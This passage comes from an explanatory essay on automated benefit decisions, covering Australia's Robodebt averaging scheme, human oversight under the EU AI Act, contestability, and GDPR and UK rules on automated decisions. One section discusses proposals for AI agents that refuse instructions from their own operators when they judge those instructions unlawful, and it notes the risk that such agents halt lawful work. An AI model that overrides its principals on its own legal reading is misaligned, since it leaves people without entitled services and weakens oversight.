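The system treats him as having hidden A$1,300 of earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$16,900 in all. The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. For simplicity, suppose he received A$500 a fortnight and would lose 50 cents for every dollar he earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,300 would reduce each payment by A$600, more than its full amount, so the system bills him for all 13 payments, or A$6,500, although he owes nothing.

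Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the official inquiry, singled out students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The program calculated correctly, and its yearly totals matched the tax office's. A test of the program against its specification would have passed. The error was in the specification, which used an annual average where the law required fortnightly income. Checking a single case like this one by hand against the Act would have exposed it.

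In late 2014, before the launch, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Ministers received a briefing in February 2015 that the law would have to change. But the proposal prepared for Cabinet in March left out averaging and said that no legislation was necessary, according to the findings quoted by Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. It neither asked Parliament to change the rule nor had designers build a system that complied with it.

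LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from their later benefits, took their tax refunds and sent private debt collectors after them.

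People who challenged their debts often won. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that reviewed government decisions had rejected averaging on about 29 occasions. The government kept using averaging and didn't appeal to a court, which could have settled the question. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

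The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, warned in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. That November the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, accepting that the debt was invalid. The court's 2021 declaration covers debts for which the government had averaged tax data but no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income. So an average could help prove a debt if there was evidence of steady pay, and designers could have built that condition into the system. It would have treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and raised no debt until someone had obtained payslips or an employer's confirmation. This would have required more staff and probably recovered less money.

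In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It concluded that averaging was inaccurate as well as unlawful, and that the false debts had caused great suffering, including suicides. Holmes was struck by how little interest officials had taken in whether the scheme was legal. She recommended that where government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. She also wanted departments to consult advocacy groups before changing the social security system. A welfare adviser would probably have quickly spotted the problem with averaging.

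When Justice Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which also covers a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. One was the official who misled the Ombudsman, and the other had misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal.

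Australia later changed both the rule and the data. Since December 2020, recipients have reported what employers paid them in a fortnight, instead of what they earned in it, and employers' payroll software sends the tax office a record of each payment. A system can compare those two figures without averaging.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires designers to make sure that a person can catch a system's mistakes. Its strictest design rules apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Act doesn't bind a British council, so suppose that the woman lives in an EU country.

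Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer (the "provider" in the Act) could reasonably foresee. Oversight has to suit the risks, the context and how independently the system operates. The developer must build the necessary measures into the system where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article then lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

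| Article 14 requires that the overseer can | In the benefits office |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | She knows that tax records arrive weeks late, and can see that refusals doubled after an update |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that an 87 on the screen may lead her to discount the dismissal letter |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 87 is a probability or only a ranking |
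| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can award benefit despite the 87, or reverse a refusal |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt refusals and send waiting claims to caseworkers |

Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can drop this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

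These requirements aren't equally demanding. Testers can check for a stop procedure by stopping the system. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test, and a developer might claim to meet the requirement with a warning in the manual, although knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Almada thinks human oversight suits regulation by design because almost everyone supports it. But words like "effectively" and "appropriate" need the same translation as "reasonable". Much of that work falls to European standards bodies, because a system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Committees of technical experts, many from industry, will choose many of the interpretations that developers code.

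A caseworker who signs every refusal doesn't automatically provide this oversight. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires someone "on the loop" who is able and prepared to intervene, whereas a compulsory approver is "in the loop". One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux treat the combination as a design problem. In the benefits office, the caseworker would be looking for errors in refusals he had approved himself. The council could give the oversight role to a supervisor who sees a sample of complete files, including cases where the caseworker and the system agreed.

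Article 26 requires the council, as deployer, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Such support would have helped the Polish job-centre clerks. Where the council controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and alert the developer and the authorities.

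The council also has to tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. An employer has to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Public authorities must register their use and may not use a system that isn't in the EU's database. Deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for benefits cases, since an appeal can take longer and Robodebt pursued people over payments they had received five years earlier.

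These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The European Commission gave unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay.

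The EU AI Act might not have stopped a European Robodebt. It doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule. Even if it had applied, an overseer who compared each debt with the department's instructions would have found nothing wrong. She would have needed to know that the instructions conflicted with the Social Security Act, and to have the authority to halt a scheme the Cabinet had approved.

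### Building for people who disagree

The claimant is often the first to know that a decision is wrong, but Article 14 gives her no controls. *Contestability* is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), Almada argued that these rights achieve little if designers think about them only after the system is running. He proposed *contestability by design*, in which designers prepare for challenges throughout a system's development and use. He saw this as part of the GDPR's existing duty to design for data protection.

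For the woman's claim, this might mean a letter that identifies the old wages, a link for uploading her dismissal letter, and a caseworker who can correct the wages and rerun the claim. The system would have to keep the data and software version behind the original refusal so that someone could reconstruct it. It could also delay the refusal until the caseworker had reviewed the claim.

Robodebt did let people respond, but they had to disprove a debt with documents that many no longer had. So it matters who has to produce the evidence. If the council must show what she earned in the relevant weeks, she can contest a refusal by pointing out that it hasn't. But if she must prove that she earned nothing, even a good appeals page may not help.

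Successful challenges should also lead to changes in the system. Each of the 29 or so tribunal rulings dealt with one person's debt, while the software went on producing debts by the same method. If a system records which rule it applied to each case, then when a tribunal rejects a rule, the system can search for everyone else the rule affected and pause new decisions until a lawyer has reviewed it. This would help the many people who never appeal. It wouldn't force a department to take notice, since the officials running Robodebt could have read the rulings without any software.

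### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

A more ambitious idea is to build systems that won't carry out an unlawful policy. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues, proposes this for AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. It argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, designers should make agents that obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal instructions, even from the people they work for. Under this proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents, which would not require giving them any rights.

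Earlier proposals for putting law into software mostly would have had programmers translate a few rules into code, which works badly for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and his colleagues point out that language models can already read statutes and apply them to facts, so a designer could train an agent to follow the law as written instead of coding one reading of each rule. This eases the translation problem, but someone still has to test whether the agent reads the law correctly, and for open-ended standards there may be no agreed answers to test it against.

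The argument for law-following agents is particularly strong for governments. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs other people's help, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If obedient software replaces those people, that protection disappears. A benefits agency that used law-following agents would restore some of it. An agent told to raise a debt based on averaged annual income could check the instruction against the fortnightly income test and decline.

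But Robodebt also shows how hard it is to decide whose view of the law such an agent should follow. The department's lawyers doubted averaging in 2014. In 2017 the department obtained legal advice more favourable to the scheme, which the Royal Commission found was wrong and the result of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. An agent that deferred to the department's latest advice would have kept issuing debts. Trusting its own reading of the Act would have led it to stop, but would also lead it to stop lawful payments whenever it misread the Act. When an agent and its department disagree, the agent could hold back the disputed decisions and refer the legal question to a court or tribunal. The department would then need a rule about what to pay people while they wait.

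## Is there a good case for a right to a human decision?

Suppose the designers succeed, and the council's system applies the income rule correctly, gives the true reasons for each refusal and accepts new evidence. Some people would say the council still owes the woman a decision by a person.

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes three rights that people may have in mind. They are a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the machine from the start, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions altogether. A right to contest would let the woman appeal to a caseworker. A right to opt out would let her ask for a caseworker to decide her claim when she applies. Excluding machines would stop the council from letting software decide anyone's claim, even for people who would prefer it, so a good argument for an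 appeal may not justify exclusion.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the most thorough case against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered state decisions about individuals, in fields such as welfare and bail, where there are many cases and enough past data for good predictions. He pointed out that people choose every system's data and purpose, so in a loose sense people make all its decisions. The right therefore adds something only if a person must exercise judgment after the system has classified the claimant. Huq examined the possible justifications for requiring this and found that none supports a general right.

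### Facts that the categories miss

An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one person took the trouble to look into the result. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful example in favor of a right to a human decision.

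The principle behind a right to a human decision is *individual justice*, the idea that decision-makers should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this principle. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects that predictive algorithms in courts rely on patterns across a population, whereas the law has traditionally tried to evaluate the particular person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that decision-makers have a duty to rule out the possibility that a person is an exception before applying such a rule, and to take more care where a mistake would do more harm.

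Huq uses the example of a laptop to explain what is wrong with judging someone on statistics. Its screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, and a friend believes it because she sees it. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions. It works less well when the state decides what someone did and holds her responsible, because a penalty that doesn't depend on her conduct can't deter her. The council's score of 87 is like the owner's evidence, and a payslip is like the friend's. That is a good reason for the council to look at the payslip, but it doesn't show that a human has to do so, because software can look at payslips too.

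He also doubts that human review is the right remedy for people like Taylor. If the law lists the facts that count, he argues, a claimant gains nothing by telling an official about other facts. A driver doing 60 in a 50 zone can't get off by describing the empty road, though she might if the rule only told her to drive reasonably. People with weak claims will also appeal, and whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth and education than on the merits, so reviewers will reverse some correct refusals. If the system's data leave out something important, Huq would rather fix the data for everyone than have officials correct one case at a time.

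His point about fixed rules is the least convincing of these, at least for benefits. Taylor needed someone to correct a false record, not to consider an unusual fact, and so does the woman with the old wages. The point about who appeals is stronger, but it is also a reason to send every proposed refusal to a person, as Sheehy and Ng suggest, instead of waiting for claimants to ask. Fixing the data is a good idea, but it doesn't help a claimant pay this month's rent, and an office often learns that its data are wrong because somebody appealed.

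So the argument supports human review of refusals, preferably before they take effect. It gives little support for having a person make the first decision on every claim, because most claims contain nothing unusual to notice. The argument will also weaken as software gets better at reading a dismissal letter and asking a sensible question about it.

### Someone who could be in her place

A claimant might want a person to decide even if that person noticed nothing new. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a human judge, unlike a machine, can ask whether he would have done the same in the defendant's circumstances. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think that the judge should also be vulnerable to judgment. They call this *role-reversibility*, and suggest that courts will be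 ready for robot judges when robots can be defendants too. They mainly use the example of the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant next year, so citizens are in effect ruling themselves. In their view, this is a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines become better in every practical respect.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, if being subject to the law matters mainly because it makes human judges careful, an AI judge that is careful for some other reason may not need to be subject to it. The role-reversibility argument also fits juries better than benefits offices, because courts draw jurors from the same public as defendants, while a caseworker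 with a secure job may never have to claim housing benefit.

Both articles belong to a wider debate about dignity, a word that Huq distrusts. A 2011 survey found five meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions. Santa Clara University's *Is dignity a bad idea for AI ethics* defends the concept, but reports critics' complaint that both sides of some AI debates can use it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* is more specific, arguing that when a decision could seriously harm someone, respecting her dignity requires a respectful deliberation that weighs her unique circumstances, but not a decision in her favour. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) observes that officials treat people as numbers too, but that fully automated decisions differ because they usually take in no further information about the person,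 which designers can at least partly correct.

Huq also questions whether human deciders are better for dignity. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. He mentions that users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. People who claim welfare face a lot of stigma, so some might feel the same.

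This objection is a good reason not to make everyone see an official, but it carries little weight against letting people choose. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, proposes that states reserve for people any task that would risk violating dignity if a machine did it, and that individuals generally be able to choose contact with a human. For housing benefit, the case for choice is stronger, because some claimants would hate telling a stranger how they lost their jobs and others would hate typing it into a form.

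### An official who can give reasons

Refusing a benefit is an exercise of public power. On one view of legitimacy, only an official who can explain the refusal, and can lose their job over it, should exercise that power. Huq replies that the state often acts without giving explicit reasons, as it typically does when police officers stop people in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the system's purpose and data.

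Those earlier reasons can justify a policy without explaining how the council applied it. The woman can learn from them why the council counts income, but not why it counted wages from a job she no longer has. The other examples show that a state can function without explaining everything it does, but that is a weak reason to stop explaining benefit refusals.

A human signature doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals from the hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) explains that a human referee would sign the draft if he agreed with it, but if he disagreed, he would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The prospect of an investigation would give a busy referee a reason to agree. He could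 hardly study a long transcript in five minutes, so most of the reasoning he signed would come from the software.

An office can probably withdraw a bad system more easily than it can dismiss a bad caseworker, but it needs an official, perhaps the head of the department, who will be held responsible for failing to withdraw it. Legitimacy therefore requires someone who answers for the rules and someone who can explain a refusal on appeal, but it doesn't require a person to make each first decision.

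A better argument for human deciders in the same area is that they are slow and expensive. When every decision takes staff time, the state makes fewer of them. Robodebt could hardly have sent so many notices if an official had needed to work out each debt. Huq recognises this effect but notes that its value depends on what the state is doing, since slow decisions also delay payments. He also doubts that scattered individuals can restrain a government by exercising a right one at a time. A law against issuing debts that no official has checked would restrain it more directly, and would also protect people who never complain.

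### Mercy

An official can also decide not to impose a consequence that the rules allow. *Mercy in Context* describes mercy as tempering the harshness of general rules, and cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who likens merciful judgment to the way people read novels, with attention to a whole life. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules can't fully explain it. Machines may therefore make decisions more just and still struggle with mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, go further and claim that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. Software could write off some debts, so their claim depends on a demanding idea of mercy, which they connect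 to role-reversibility.

Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right. But a prisoner who has no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask someone who has the power to grant one. Huq also argues that mercy has become rare even in criminal justice, so automated systems would be an odd place to start reviving it.

A benefits office has little room for mercy. The law determines who qualifies, and a caseworker can't pay an ineligible claimant just because he feels sorry for her. He has more freedom after an overpayment, when the council decides whether to take the money back and how fast. Mercy is a reason to have a person make that decision, but it doesn't show that a person should decide eligibility.

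An official with discretion can also refuse to apply a rule he thinks unjust. Huq grants that a liberal democracy may want people at the end of the process who can second-guess its lawmakers, although he thinks other institutions could do this. Robodebt is a discouraging example, because the lawyers who doubted it and the tribunal members who ruled against it could not stop it.

### A right to a better decision

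Huq tentatively proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision* in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, and people could go to court to enforce this. Huq thinks machines should not be used where there is nothing suitable to predict, as critics say of software that scores teachers, or where the decision has an ethical element. The second exclusion is large, since he accepts that many questions before the courts have an ethical element.

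In *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese endorses most of this and presents it as a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. An agency would compare the two for each task. If the machine did better on what matters, that would be an initial case against any right to have a human decide instead. Coglianese would still require thorough design, testing and repeated audits, and he accepts that people may do better in one-off situations and on fundamental choices about values.

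Coglianese also expects attitudes to change. eBay offers an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and he reports that customers who use it are more likely to come back than customers who never have a dispute. Frequent traders probably have more disputes and would come back anyway, so this is weak evidence that people like the tool. Applicants who have waited years for a hearing might well prefer a machine. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, as Lobel already does.

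In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that arguments starting from how badly humans decide leave out much of what deciding about people involves, including special emotional and moral considerations. Coglianese could reply that a good comparison would include those considerations. But an agency can count wrongful refusals far more easily than it can measure whether anybody listened, and it will be tempted to compare only what it can count.

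A more serious problem is what happens to someone when the better system makes a mistake about them. Huq says an error doesn't by itself show that anyone was legally or morally wronged. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting that some innocent people will go to prison. He would ask whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. But convicted people can appeal, which shows that a society can accept that a process will sometimes fail and still correct the failures it finds.

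The woman would also find a right to good calibration hard to use. She knows that she lost her job and can tell a caseworker so. To show that the system is badly calibrated, she would need data on thousands of other claimants and someone to analyse it. Audits can protect her without her doing anything, which is partly why Huq prefers them to individual review. But she can't learn from an audit whether the refusal of her own claim was wrong.

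### What people consider fair

Surveys suggest that many people want a human to decide even when they think a machine would be more even-handed. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022, and 71 per cent opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, while 7 per cent were in favour. Yet 47 per cent thought AI would be better than people at evaluating all applicants in the same way, and 15 per cent thought it would be worse. At least 18 per cent must therefore have thought AI more consistent and still opposed letting it decide.

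People show a similar preference for human judges. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", the tendency to see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found this gap in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. It seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that an AI judge would let people speak or understand their point of view.

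That is awkward for the dignity argument, because it suggests that many people want a human judge because they expect a better result. If so, they might change their minds once they saw that a system made fewer mistakes. In a Dutch survey experiment with 958 people, published in 2020, Theo Araujo and colleagues found that participants had mixed views about automated decisions in general but often rated specific ones as highly as those of human experts, or higher.

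None of these people had money at stake in the answer. People can also feel fairly treated when they have not been, since a friendly caseworker can wrongly refuse a claim and leave the claimant satisfied with the conversation.

### Two hard cases

Suppose tests show that, out of every 1,000 people entitled to housing benefit, the council's caseworkers wrongly refuse 60 and its AI system wrongly refuses 40. Claimants still want a person to decide. If the council agrees, 20 more people in every 1,000 will go without money they are entitled to.

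Something like this happened in Flint, Michigan. As Huq recounts, the city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure, went back to relying on human judgment, and found far fewer defective pipes.

Unlike Flint, the council can keep the system and have a person review only the refusals. A reviewer who caught half of the wrongful refusals would reduce them from 40 to 20. Even an incompetent reviewer couldn't raise the number above 40, because he would never see the claims the system had approved. Reviews would cost money and take time, and the reviewer might approve some people who don't qualify, so the council would have to decide how many wrongful payments it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. It could also tell claimants both error rates and let them choose a caseworker from the start. A claimant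 who did so would take most of the extra risk herself. In Flint, following people's preference for human judgment is much harder to defend, because a crew that digs in the wrong place leaves somebody else with a dangerous pipe.

Now suppose a human caseworker is faster and kinder than the system. She phones claimants, gives them the benefit of the doubt and pays within two days, while the system waits three weeks for records to match. But her colleague is much stricter, so whether a claimant can pay the rent depends on which caseworker opens the file.

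American judges gained more freedom in 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding. In a study that Huq cites, Crystal Yang found that sentencing disparities between judges then doubled, and that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive six more months. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. Huq doubts that judges were simply fitting sentences more closely to each defendant.

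Kindness can be unfair in the same way if it goes mostly to people whom the caseworker finds sympathetic. But consistency does little for someone who loses her home in the second week. The council could let caseworkers pay quickly on their own judgment, require a second opinion before anyone refuses, and assign files at random so that it can compare how often each caseworker pays. This is a good case for a human first decision, but only if the human is faster. If the system could pay within two days, the council would need another reason to have caseworkers decide first.

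### The person being judged

Most proposals for human involvement concern the official, for example whether he has enough time or trusts the score too much. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on this professional and neglects the person he is judging. Ji would also ask whether that person has a chance to understand, question and reshape the decision. In Ji's view, even work on how people can reverse a decision starts too late, because by then an institution has already decided which outcome they should want.

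Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as a career, where people may not yet know what they want. That part of the argument hardly applies to the woman, who knows she wants her rent paid, but the complaint about oversight does. The council could give its caseworker training, time and full authority to override the score without giving her his phone number.

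## How do current laws tell a human decision from an automated one?

The letter refusing the woman's claim carries a caseworker's name, so the council would say a person refused her. Her rights may depend on whether that is true. Many laws entitle people to a notice, an explanation or a human reviewer if a machine decided about them, but not if a person did. Lawmakers therefore need to define the threshold where a human decision ends and an automated one begins. The EU's main rule applies only if a machine decided alone, while a new law in Colorado applies if the machine's output materially influenced the result.

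### "Solely" in EU law

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing housing benefit has a legal effect, so if the woman lived in the EU, she and the council would be arguing about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

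The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally need a law authorising automation, because claimants have no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent when they need the money. German administrative law, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment.

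Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2017, the council's decision can still be "solely" automated for the purposes of Article 22 even if somebody clicks "approve". To count as human involvement, the review must be done by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. By that standard, decisions are still automated if a caseworker approves refusals in two seconds, but someone has to prove how quickly he approved them.

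The word "decision" can be as hard to apply as "solely". A rule like Article 22 would cover the British benefits ministry's risk flags only if an investigation affects someone about as much as a legal decision would. The ministry could argue that checking a claim doesn't affect the claimant that much. A claimant whose payments stopped during the investigation would have a much stronger argument than one who only had to send in a payslip.

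### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

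The Court disagreed in case C-634/21 and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of how it had scored her. The lender would owe her one but couldn't give it, because it hadn't calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which organisations must respect even if nobody complains.

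Under the ruling, if a council buys its scores and its caseworkers nearly always refuse claimants who score above 80, the vendor's score may be an automated decision, even though the vendor never writes to a claimant. The ruling applies less directly when the council calculates the score itself. There is then only one organisation, and the question is again whether its caseworkers do anything meaningful with the score.

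The Court didn't define "strongly". SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive. Counting how often a lender follows the score won't settle the matter, because a lender that carefully checks every file and agrees with a reliable score 95 per cent of the time has the same agreement rate as one that accepts the score unchecked in those 95 per cent of cases. A court would have to look at what the lender's staff did with the other evidence.

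In February 2025 the Court ruled on what people can demand once Article 22 applies. An Austrian woman had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The Court held that the company had to give her an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result, and that giving her a formula would not be enough.

### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined what human reviewers did in practice. In April 2023 it ruled on cases that drivers, mostly from the UK, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work on the app. Uber said specialist staff in Kraków had first reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

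The appeal judges concluded that the human part in Uber's deactivations of drivers was hardly more than symbolic. Uber hadn't adequately shown what its reviewers did or what qualified them to do it, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers before deactivating them. A reviewer who never speaks to anyone can only check the system's data against itself. The woman claiming housing benefit could also complain that nobody spoke to her, since one phone call would have told the caseworker that she had lost her job.

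The drivers also won access to more information about systems that weren't used to dismiss anyone, including Uber's software for allocating rides and setting fares, and Ola's fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles. One ride matters little to a driver, but software that allocates all the rides largely determines what he earns. The companies' trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything.

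Both lines of cases treat some decisions as "solely" automated even though a person was involved. In the Amsterdam cases, the judges discounted a human who did too little, and in SCHUFA, the Court of Justice attributed the decision to a company other than the lender. Neither line helps someone whose caseworker reads the file properly but still gives the score too much weight.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

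In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The article would state when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of opening with a person's right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also described the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

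That change alone is smaller than it sounds, because the Commission kept the three exceptions and wrote that organisations may automate significant decisions "only" in those cases. A company that automated such a decision in any other case would break the law under either wording. People might find a permission harder to invoke than a right, and courts might interpret a permission more broadly, but the Commission's change to the contract exception would probably affect more people.

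Under the current European guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if a less intrusive method would also work. A bank that could have an employee read loan applications therefore struggles to show that it needs a machine to decide them. The Commission's proposal would let the bank use the contract exception even if a person could make the decision. Almost any lender or insurer could then argue that its automated decisions qualify. The change would make little difference to the woman with the benefit claim, because she has no contract with the council.

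National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft from early 2026 that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The governments' later draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), seems to restore the wording about a person's right but keep the change to contracts. Its explanatory text confirms that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one. This rule compares only automated methods, so a bank wouldn't have to consider whether it would be less intrusive for an employee to decide.

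The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the summary in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor the one by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, mentions Article 22. The June draft is a useful guide to what governments want from the article, but the October wording may differ. The European Parliament hadn't adopted its own position by early November, and negotiations can't start until it does, so the 2018 wording still applies.

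### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, as long as they provide safeguards.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C sets out safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could change the threshold without a new Act.

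A council that uses health data to assess a disabled tenant's claim can automate the decision only if she explicitly consents, or if a law requires or authorises the decision and there is a recognised reason of substantial public interest. If the woman who lost her job gave the council no health data, it could automate her refusal more easily. Two people claiming the same benefit could therefore have different protection against automated decisions.

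"Meaningful" needs explaining, and the UK's data-protection regulator has tried to do so in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, after an update in March, so the final criteria may differ. According to the draft, the human reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
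- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

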